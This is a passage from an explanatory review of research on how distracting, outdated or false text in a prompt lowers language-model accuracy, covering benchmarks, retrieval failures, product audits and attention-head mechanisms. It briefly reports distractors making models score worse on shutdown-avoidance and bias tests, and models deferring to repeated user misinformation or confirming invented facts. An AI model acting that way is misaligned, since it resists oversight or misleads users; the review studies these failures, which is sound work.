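The researchers then added 8 or 16 other students with their grades to the prompt. All the models made smaller errors, and Opus 4's predictions stayed closely tied to hours of study however long it reasoned. The models seem to have looked for the most similar students among the examples and used their grades as a guide.

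Sleep and stress barely correlate with grades in the data, so they don't quite fit the usual meaning of "spurious features", the term Gema and colleagues use for them. The model drew the connection from its general knowledge. The connection is reasonable, since tired and anxious students might well get lower marks, and a model given no examples has no evidence that these students don't follow that pattern. Some of the error therefore comes from a lack of information about the dataset, which would explain why a few examples corrected most of it.

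### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* introduced a broader test, NoisyBench, in January 2026. It draws 2,766 questions from 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment (here, social bias and attitudes such as wanting to avoid shutdown). Each question appears on its own and with three kinds of distractor: random documents, random chats between other users and a chatbot, and hard negatives. Most of the distractors exceed 12,000 tokens. The retrieval datasets came with their own hard negatives, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rest. A language model also checked these texts, so it may have missed some that change the right answer.

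The study's headline result is a drop of up to 80%. It refers to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, whose average fell by 80.6% with hard negatives, from 32.4 to 6.3. But that average is a harmonic mean:

H = n / Σ_i (1/x_i)

Here x_i is the score on dataset i, and n is the number of datasets. A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate the result. On TauBench Retail, a dataset of customer-service tasks, the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, and the reciprocals of all 11 scores add up to 1.74, so this dataset accounts for 72% of the sum. When it is excluded, the drop in the harmonic mean is 51%.

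The next table compares the published drops with drops in the ordinary average, recalculated from the same scores.

| Model | Random documents, published | Random documents, ordinary average | Hard negatives, published | Hard negatives, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 7.5% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6% | 8.2% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
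| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 13.0% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 14.3% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 21.9% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 25.4% | 80.6% | 44.7% |

The losses are still large, and hard negatives still cause the largest ones in every model. But the distilled model no longer looks so different from the others, and a loss of 20 to 45% summarizes the effect of hard negatives better than "up to 80%".

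The scores also measure different things. Most are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, with k set to 8 unless the dataset specified another value. If a distractor cuts a model's success rate per attempt from 100% to 50%, pass@8 falls only to 99.6%, so it can hide a serious loss for someone who asks once. TauBench instead requires all k attempts to succeed, which magnifies small losses of reliability.

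#### The claim about alignment

*Lost in the Noise* also claims that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned. It cites scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, which fell from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. However, the paper's results table shows that those drops occurred with hard negatives. Gemini scored 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chats, while DeepSeek scored 87.0% and 85.0%.

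Other results support the claim better. On questions about survival instinct, random chats lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7, while hard negatives barely changed it. But the direction of the effect on safety depended on the test. On prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%, and refusals of harmless questions did not generally increase in a separate test.

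#### When tools stop helping

An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search or a calculation, and receives the results as new text in its prompt. *Lost in the Noise* gave reasoning models a retriever, a calculator and other tools, and had them plan in several steps. The tools improved the models' scores on questions without distractors, but with each of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the same models without tools.

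The study offers several explanations. Agents may use whatever a tool returns without checking it, a wrong idea from one step can become an assumption in the next, and a distractor can prompt further searches that bring in more irrelevant text. These are all plausible, but the comparison changed both the tools and the planning, so it can't separate their effects. A useful next test would be to remove the retriever but keep the calculator.

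Later benchmarks separate some of the possible causes. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) distinguishes irrelevant material in the user's instructions from redundant or misleading tool output, and bases its categories on logs of real interactions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), built from 199 tool-use tasks, includes a test that gives the agent a hard negative in the form of an extra tool that resembles the right one but does the wrong thing.

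#### Accuracy and reasoning length

To study reasoning length, *Lost in the Noise* used Gema and colleagues' ranking method with five answers per question. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others. With hard negatives as distractors, they were less accurate on all four. The study concludes that extra reasoning lowers accuracy when distractors are present.

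The change on the two datasets where longer answers had been better is interesting. But ranking by length has the same weakness here as in the counting task, and the models were not asked to reason for more or less time.

The study also found that models wrote more reasoning and gave fewer right answers when the distractor was closer in meaning to the question. Longer distractors did not have this effect and were associated with slightly shorter output. Mixing several kinds of distractor did more harm than using any one kind at the same total length. Larger Qwen3 models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models lost almost the same amount.

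### Why the findings on longer reasoning differ

In the gibberish experiments of July 2026, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that asking gpt-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, to work step by step cut its loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 percentage points. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, the loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6 points, perhaps because reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

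The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| Study | Distractor | How reasoning varied | Result of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues, counting | Numbers or code next to a trivial question | Requested amount, and ranking by length | Worse for Opus 4, mixed for others |
| *Lost in the Noise* | Hard negatives | Ranking by length | Longer answers less accurate |
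| Zhang and colleagues | Made-up words | Effort setting, or a request for step-by-step work | Much more stable at first, then little change |

The amounts of reasoning in the two studies may hardly overlap. On MMLU-Pro without gibberish, gpt-5.4 used an average of 129 reasoning tokens at low effort and 486 at high effort. Gema and colleagues gave Claude models budgets of 1,024 tokens or more, though the models did not have to use them fully. A little reasoning could remove most careless mistakes, while much more adds opportunities for new ones. Consistent with this, raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses of gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5.

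Writing out more working helps models avoid calculation errors, but it doesn't help much when they have misunderstood the problem. Gibberish mainly caused calculation errors in gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, and these largely disappeared at high reasoning effort. The errors that remained often came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule. Models made the same kind of mistake when they treated a question about rooms as the birthday paradox.

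Made-up words also give a model nothing to reason about, whereas a hard negative looks like evidence. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this difference by making distractors more similar to the target while keeping their number fixed. Accuracy fell in mathematics and especially in analogy problems, where similar distractors suggested a competing rule. It did not fall in a task where names in the question identified the relevant chain of facts. Similarity therefore does most harm when the model cannot easily tell which material belongs to the question.

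#### Unrelated text can shorten the reasoning

A distractor can also change how much a model reasons. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five models they tested wrote less reasoning and solved fewer problems.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
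|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The traces of one model, Qwen3-32B, showed no sign of confusion about the task. They mentioned the plays briefly or not at all. Most of the lost reasoning would have come after the model's first answer, when it normally checks its work.

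To test whether the irrelevant text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite that part with different text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no extra text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The reasoning before the removed tokens was identical, so the difference came from the text in the prompt.

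Less reasoning did not always lead to more errors. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, on GPQA science questions that came second in a chat, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. On the olympiad problems, the two models tested by difficulty lost most of their accuracy on medium and hard problems, where checking is presumably more useful.

These results fit the finding that similar distractors lengthen reasoning. A model may examine a passage that looks relevant but stop reasoning early when the passage is plainly irrelevant. If so, a long trace may mean that the model is considering the distractor when it is a hard negative, but that the model is still checking its answer when the distractor is Shakespeare.

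The same study has the most direct test of whether more reasoning helps. The researchers took the traces written after the Shakespeare extract and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the extract still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, close to its original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the extract and 69.3% without it, still well below its original 74.5%. With 400 problems, the gains with the extract in place are only about five problems for Gemma and three for Qwen. Extra checking seems to work better without the irrelevant text, at least for Gemma.

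#### Differences between models

Other tests in 2026 have not revealed a general rule about reasoning models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept a deduction at four steps and added irrelevant rules. The reasoning models gpt-oss:20b and phi4-reasoning:plus answered every question correctly with 128 extra rules, but deepseek-r1:14b's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 extra rules. Some models without special reasoning training remained highly reliable.

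Reasoning may make distraction worse when the input includes images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant parts of a picture more often than their base models did, and that these mentions were more common in wrong answers. A mention alone doesn't show that the detail caused the error, since a model may mention a detail to dismiss it.

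Accuracy can also change without a matching change in robustness. *MemoReason* (2026) compared questions about real facts with fictitious counterparts, where a model's parametric knowledge does not help. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the fictitious questions was 87.7% at low reasoning effort, 89.9% at medium and 88.3% at high. Its accuracy on the factual questions was 3.1 to 4.4 points higher at every setting.

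## Retrieved documents that are wrong or nearly right: experiments and product audits

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the irrelevant text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program selects the text that most resembles the question, so when the search goes wrong, it tends to return something like a hard negative.

### How a misleading passage reaches the prompt

A typical system works in four steps:

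1. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, and a small model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject.
2. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search query. In *agentic search*, the language model writes the queries itself, reads the results and can search again.
3. The search program scores every passage against the query and returns the few with the highest scores.
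4. The system copies those passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

A common score is the cosine similarity between the query's vector q and the passage's vector d:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the query's vector and the passage's vector point in the same direction. The formula doesn't measure whether the passage is true, and replacing "2024" with "2025" in the passage may barely change its vector. Some search engines also consider a page's date or source, but a page about last year's record can still outrank one about this year's.

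Each step can let in a misleading passage. The collection may already contain a false page, a query with the wrong year can misdirect the search, and outdated pages can displace the current one from the results. Even if the search finds the right page, the model may rely on a worse one returned with it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these possibilities with the record for the most Album of the Year awards.

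| Problem | Content of the passage |
|---|---|
| Out of date | Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea share the record with four wins (true until February 2024) |
| Answers a different question | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists |
| Old news with a new date | The passage about Coyne and Ghenea, republished in 2026 |
| False | John Hanes holds the record with six wins |

Coyne and Ghenea are sound engineers, so the sentence about Taylor Swift is true but answers a narrower question than the one asked. It is also the newest of the genuine passages, so a model that always relied on the latest page would select it.

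### Changing the answer in a document

A knowledge conflict occurs when a document contradicts something a model has learned. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts automatically by *entity substitution*. Their program found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with a different answer. A model that gives the new answer has followed the passage, and one that gives the original answer has probably relied on its weights.

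Early results conflicted. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the models in one early study kept the trained answer 47% of the time, whereas later models tested by Xie and colleagues followed a false passage 96% of the time. Xie and colleagues had a language model write fluent text supporting the wrong answer, instead of only swapping a name. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. That is plausible, though the two studies also used models of different generations.

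Swapping a name in a passage can produce poor evidence. If "Madrid" replaces "Paris" in a passage about a capital on the Seine, the rest of the passage still describes Paris. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) also notes that substitution can break a passage's grammar, which may itself lower performance. A model that rejects such a passage may be reacting to the inconsistency or the bad grammar rather than to the false fact.

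Search usually returns several passages, and they may disagree. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) varied the share of passages that contained the substitute answer.

| Passages altered | Model gave the original answer | Model gave the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 68.1% |

The original answer did better at every mixture of passages, either because the model already knew it or because the unaltered passages read more naturally. If the model had simply followed the majority, the first and third rows would mirror each other. But the model never gave the original answer when no passage contained it, so its memory seems only to have helped it choose among the answers in the passages.

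### Two errors, and what decides between them

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests both whether models accept false documents and whether they reject correct ones, because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test with only false ones. The researchers collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They asked each question alone, then with the original document, then with altered versions. In the altered versions, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

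All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The middle column covers questions that the model got right on its own, and the last column covers questions that it got wrong on its own.

| Model | Followed a wrong document | Kept its wrong answer despite a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
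| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Elsewhere, *ClashEval* reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus, exactly half the figures above. These lower figures appear to average over both types of case, so they understate how often a model abandons a correct answer.

Following a wrong document was by far the commoner error, but that doesn't make deference a bad policy. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly alone and 94.1% with the right document. With a false document, it kept its own answer in about a third of the cases where that answer was right, which would leave about 15% correct overall. If f is the share of documents that are false, the documents stop helping on average when

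0.941(1 − f) + 0.153f = 0.467

which gives f ≈ 0.60. This rough calculation assumes that a false document never turns a wrong answer into a right one. It suggests that GPT-4o would gain from reading documents even if half of them were false. On news questions, where it scored 8.8% alone and 97.1% with the right article, it had almost nothing to lose.

#### Confidence and plausibility

Two things helped to predict whether a model would keep its own answer or switch to the document's. One was the model's confidence, which Wu and colleagues estimated from the probability it gave to the tokens of the answer it produced without the document. The more probable that answer, the less often the model switched. Lines fitted to the switching rate against this probability had slopes from about −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject and model. At a slope of −0.45, a model that gave its own answer a probability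 of 0.9 would switch 18 percentage points less often than one that gave it 0.5.

The other was how far the document's answer departed from the model's. GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, while the reference document listed 30 mg. The model kept its answer when the document listed 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to the document's answer when it listed the correct 30 mg, and also when it listed 45 mg, which was 50% too high.

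The scale of implausibility works only if the reference answers are correct, and GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from web pages. One printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45, apparently in seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. The "implausible" version multiplied this by ten, to about eight minutes, which is closer to the real record, and GPT-4o accepted it. At least some of the apparent failures to reject an absurd document are therefore errors in the test.

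Adding documents made the models less likely to follow a false document but also less likely to use a right one. When four similar documents accompanied the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. Claude Opus's rate fell only from 28.7% to 23.7%, and its use of a right document fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. A developer who measured only resistance to false documents would have concluded that both models had improved.

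### Conflicts in current models

Newer models still follow plausible falsehoods. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting the most tempting wrong answer. Because the models could usually answer these questions without the document, the researchers could be fairly sure that a wrong answer came from it.

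The models chose the document's answer more often than not, both on these multiple-choice questions and on an older benchmark of conflicting evidence. But they mostly rejected the overt falsehoods in the passages of FaithEval, another benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned any conflict between the document and the model's stored knowledge.

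The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. Some of this deference may be reasonable. The instructions for selecting wrong answers required a real position within the field, even if a mistaken one, and a rival theory of child development is harder to dismiss than a wrong dose. A model that accepts a well-argued case for such a theory may get the exam question wrong without being especially credulous.

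Models could detect the conflict without resolving it correctly. Gemini and the two open models mentioned a conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Every model was more likely to keep the right answer when that explanation included a warning. This doesn't show that the warning helped, because a model that has already rejected the document has to explain why its answer differs.

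Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks based on the same false claims, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim more often than the other models. Sonnet 5 refused more often, but when it did the task, it was less likely to point out the problem. Across all the models, nearly every response to the least plausible documents included a warning, compared with about a quarter of responses to the most plausible ones. The models themselves rated plausibility, so the trend might differ with ratings from subject experts.

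The researchers also built documents from the correct answers. The models occasionally flagged conflicts with these too, so a system that reported every suspected conflict would give some false alarms. Some of the flags may have been justified, since the language model that wrote these documents could have introduced mistakes.

Sun and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy on a recent model, in results summarised by *Three Regimes*. GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for parametric knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible conflicting text. Many of the wrong answers would have been right if the user had asked what the text said.

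A team at Mount Sinai tested 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation. Some of the prompts were real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* quotes one of the researchers, Eyal Klang, who thinks these models are affected more by how a claim is written than by whether it is correct. Luo and colleagues point out that the team did not first check whether each model had learned the fact that the insertion contradicted. Some of the models may therefore have had no knowledge that conflicted with the note.

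These results don't measure how often current models ignore a correct document, because Luo and colleagues selected questions that the models could already answer. That error could appear in automated grading, where a model judges an answer against a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures that occur when the reference conflicts with what the grading model learned in training. In such cases the model could mark a correct answer wrong, which is a problem for this field because many of its studies use language models as graders.

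Researchers have also looked for attention heads that favour one source over the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews evidence that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

### Passages that almost answer the question

A retrieved passage can be accurate and still mislead a model if it is about a related subject. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested this with real Google queries and 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. They compared *distracting* passages, which ranked high in the search but lacked the answer, with *random* passages, which could be about anything. Distracting passages lowered accuracy, but random passages raised it in some settings, by up to about 35%, even when the prompt already contained the passage with the answer.

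That second result attracted a lot of attention because it implied that developers might improve a system by adding irrelevant text. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced it under the original conditions and then changed them. The original experiment had asked for answers of at most five tokens, cut them off after 15, and offered the model a code to use if no passage contained the answer. It also gave chat models instructions as raw text, without the formatting they expect. If a model began with a few polite words, its reply could be cut off before it gave the correct answer.

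With a normal chat format and room for answers of up to 100 tokens, models scored higher without random passages than they had before, and adding the passages helped Llama 3 much less and several newer models not at all. The random text had probably changed the form of the answers more than their content, which also seems to explain much of the success of the unrelated prompts that Batorski and colleagues found. The 2024 result is therefore not a good reason to add random documents, but the evidence that similar passages cause harm doesn't depend on that result. *MUDDLE* (2026) applies the same distinction between topical and random distractors to whole documents with images, since most earlier work used short passages of text.

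#### Whether the passages are enough

"Contains the answer" is a crude test of whether a passage is useful. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a more careful one. A question Q and a set of passages C have *sufficient context* if

there exists an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C

For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to determine where Bob was born. It is enough if the passages also include that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it is enough if the passages also mention that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

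A system could use this definition while running, because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. However, A′ may be false. An altered document in *ClashEval* is sufficient in this sense, and a system that checked for sufficiency would accept it.

Joren and colleagues used the labels to sort the errors of 2024 models. On Musique, a dataset whose questions require several facts, 55.4% of cases lacked sufficient context, even though the dataset supplies 20 snippets per question. Better retrieval would help in those cases. But even with sufficient context, models usually answered wrongly more often than they refused to answer, and better retrieval would not fix those wrong answers. Some of them may not be model errors, because the dataset's answer sometimes contradicted the source.

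Models also declined to answer fewer questions once they had documents. These figures cover sufficient and insufficient passages together:

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0% | 18.6% |

Part of the fall is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro very likely knew some of the answers, so its 100% may have more to do with the wording of the prompt. Still, in many cases where the passages were insufficient, models gave more wrong answers than refusals. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident.

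Making models refuse every question with insufficient context would lose correct answers, since the better models still answered 35 to 62% of these questions correctly. Sometimes they could answer without the passages, and sometimes a passage supplied the one fact they were missing. For example, one question was about an actress's role in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages named the actresses in her film but not their roles in the series, and the model could supply the role from its training.

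#### Old, near-miss and false pages compared

Hu and colleagues varied the kind of misleading document while keeping the amount roughly constant. They used 144 questions about facts that change within days or weeks, and gave each model a fixed set of documents that always included the right ones. Most of the outdated and near-miss pages came from the web. A language model created the false pages by rewriting the right document with a different name in it. All the tested models reasoned at high effort.

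| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right documents only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and near-miss pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With redated and false pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| Same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages did the least harm. Earlier benchmarks contained little else, and Hu and colleagues found that a model could pass them by choosing the newest document. Near-miss pages, many of them newer than the right one, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another nine percentage points, or 13 questions. They lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by only three questions, so the effect varies between models, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

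Moving the right document within the prompt, or adding more outdated pages, made no significant difference in GPT-5.4-mini. But accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of right and outdated documents without changing their text, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of right and false documents. They conclude that models judge evidence by surface signals instead of content.

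That criticism seems a little harsh. The false documents carried addresses such as totally-real-news.info, and a careful human reader would also distrust a page from that site. Without the addresses, the reader would have to choose between two nearly identical accounts with different names. Two annotators checked 30 questions and could always identify the right answer, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other questions may have no identifiable answer. The last row of the table may therefore reflect some unfair questions as well as failures of judgement.

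### False statements repeated in a conversation

Users can also introduce false claims into the prompt, and in a long chat they can repeat them many times. A 2026 University of Arizona announcement, *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, describes a study of seven models in conversations with repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which fits *ClashEval*'s finding that a model is more likely to abandon its answer when it is less sure of it.

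Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation, which the researchers call "reverberation". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably, so its ranking is weak evidence about its beliefs.

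These models are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, five of the others, including Llama-3-70B, came out in 2024, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, says the same faults persisted throughout the three-year study. We can't tell from the results whether models released since then have the same faults.

The design also does not show whether the errors come from contextual entrainment, sycophancy or both, because a user who repeats a false statement gives the model text to copy and an opinion to agree with. Repeating the statement without the user's endorsement would help to separate the two causes.

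Models show the same weakness in conversation. *MisinfoBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are particularly vulnerable when misleading context builds up over several turns. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes how users nudged models into confirming film scenes that do not exist. The models often added accurate historical detail to the invented scenes, which would make the mistake harder for a reader to spot.

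### Errors in deployed products

The best-known failures of this kind came from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. In May 2024 the feature recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Wu and colleagues write that these answers were "presumably" due to erroneous or satirical web pages. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay on AI hallucinations, discusses another case in which Google's AI treated an April Fools' story as fact.

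Advice as odd as the glue suggestion most likely came from a retrieved joke. But a model can also memorise a joke in training, so finding a matching web page does not prove that the model retrieved it. Testing this would require asking the same model the same question with the page removed. People outside Google cannot do that, and they usually see only an answer and a few links.

Most product audits count errors but can't identify what caused them. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reports on a Columbia University test in which AI search engines were wrong over 60% of the time when citing news. The search could have returned the wrong article, or the model could have cited the right article incorrectly. The error rate doesn't distinguish between these faults, which need different repairs.

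A larger and more recent audit shares the limitation of counting errors from any cause, including gaps in the model's knowledge. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Answers about elections failed 90% of the time, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and the choice of sources. The figure to compare with other studies is the share of election answers that contained a factual error, which was nearly 36%.

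NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, comes somewhat closer to a cause, because it measures how often chatbots spread false claims. The Decoder lists the results for August 2025:

| Chatbot | Answers that spread a false claim |
|---|---|
| Inflection | 56.67% |
| Perplexity | 46.67% |
| ChatGPT, Meta | 40% |
| Copilot, Mistral | 36.67% |
| Gemini | 16.67% |
| Claude | 10% |

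Each of these figures is a multiple of 1/30, so each chatbot probably answered about 30 prompts, or a small multiple of that. With 30 prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot would differ by only one answer, but the gap between Claude and Inflection is too large to dismiss. NewsGuard had also identified 966 AI-generated news sites, many with names that sound like ordinary outlets. These sites are an obvious way for false claims to reach search results, but we can't tell from a count of repeated claims whether a chatbot found a claim there, learned it in training or accepted it from the wording of the prompt.

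#### Tracing an error through a live search

Hu and colleagues recorded what each system retrieved and then ran the model again on selected parts of it. Their method, TREKTrace, first checks whether the search returned the evidence needed for the answer. If it did not, a language model judges whether the query or the search engine caused the failure.

Whether or not the search succeeded, the method then tests the model's use of the evidence by giving it only the right documents. If the model still answers wrongly, the error is labeled *interpretation*, for instance a misread table. If it answers correctly, the method adds back the rest of the retrieved text, and a wrong answer at this point is labeled *distraction*. One wrong answer can therefore have two causes, such as a failed search and a model that would have been misled even if the search had succeeded. Human reviewers agreed closely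 with the automatic labels (Cohen's κ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

The researchers applied this to the same 144 fast-changing questions, with live web search. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. Distraction was the main cause of the remaining failures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could answer from the right documents alone, but went wrong when they also had the other pages the search returned.

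Rerunning questions without the suspect text gives the strongest evidence that retrieved text causes errors in systems close to real products, because it shows whether the answer changes. But some differences between the reruns may be due to chance, as in the gibberish experiments. Many of the questions also came from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed, so distraction may be less common among the errors that people meet in everyday searches.

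When the researchers checked the answers marked wrong, they found that some of the reference answers were out of date or otherwise faulty. In 76% of those faulty cases, the true answer had changed since someone wrote the reference, and in another 10% the supporting page no longer contained the answer. An audit of news answers that used an outdated answer key would count such cases as chatbot errors, even when the chatbot had found the current page and read it correctly.

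## What happens inside the network

If removing a retrieved page turns a wrong answer into a right one, the page caused the error, but this doesn't show how its words affected the calculation. Researchers can study that directly in open models by reading the numbers inside the network and changing them while it runs. Most of this work uses short factual prompts, such as the one about Tokyo and Beijing, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

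### Induction heads

A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the text, and each layer adds to these vectors. In simplified form, a layer turns x into x″ in two steps:

x′ = x + Σ_h h(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here h(x) is the contribution of attention head h, and the MLP is a block of calculations applied to each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight and adds a weighted average of the information from those positions to the current one. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the vector at the final position. Because a layer adds its heads' contributions together, a researcher can switch off one head by replacing h(x) with zeros, which is the kind of *ablation* used in the studies below.

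*Induction heads* are the best-known heads that copy. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. In a nonsense example from Niu and colleagues, repeating "Category 40 ids node" after "Category 40 ids node struction" makes "struction" the most probable next token.

In the standard account, this takes two attention heads. The first, in an earlier layer, adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "struction" holds a record of "node". When "node" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, attends mostly to the position with the matching record and copies "struction" from there. Researchers first described these heads in two-layer transformers and later found them in models such as Llama-3-8B.

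### Entrainment needs no repeated prefix

An induction head copies token B only when A, the token that came before it, appears again. Contextual entrainment can raise B's logit without this repetition. When Niu and colleagues put "Promotion" before a question about mangoes, the logit of "Promotion" rose even though the question didn't repeat any of the text before that word. They also point out that induction copying is largely independent of what the tokens mean, whereas the size of entrainment depends partly on meaning.

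The Tokyo prompt doesn't separate entrainment from the effect of induction heads. The word "is" comes before both "Tokyo" and the missing answer, and most of the sentence around it repeats too, so induction heads could contribute to the rise. The random words provide the clearest evidence that the two effects are different.

The usual measure of entrainment is the change in a token's logit when the context is added to the question:

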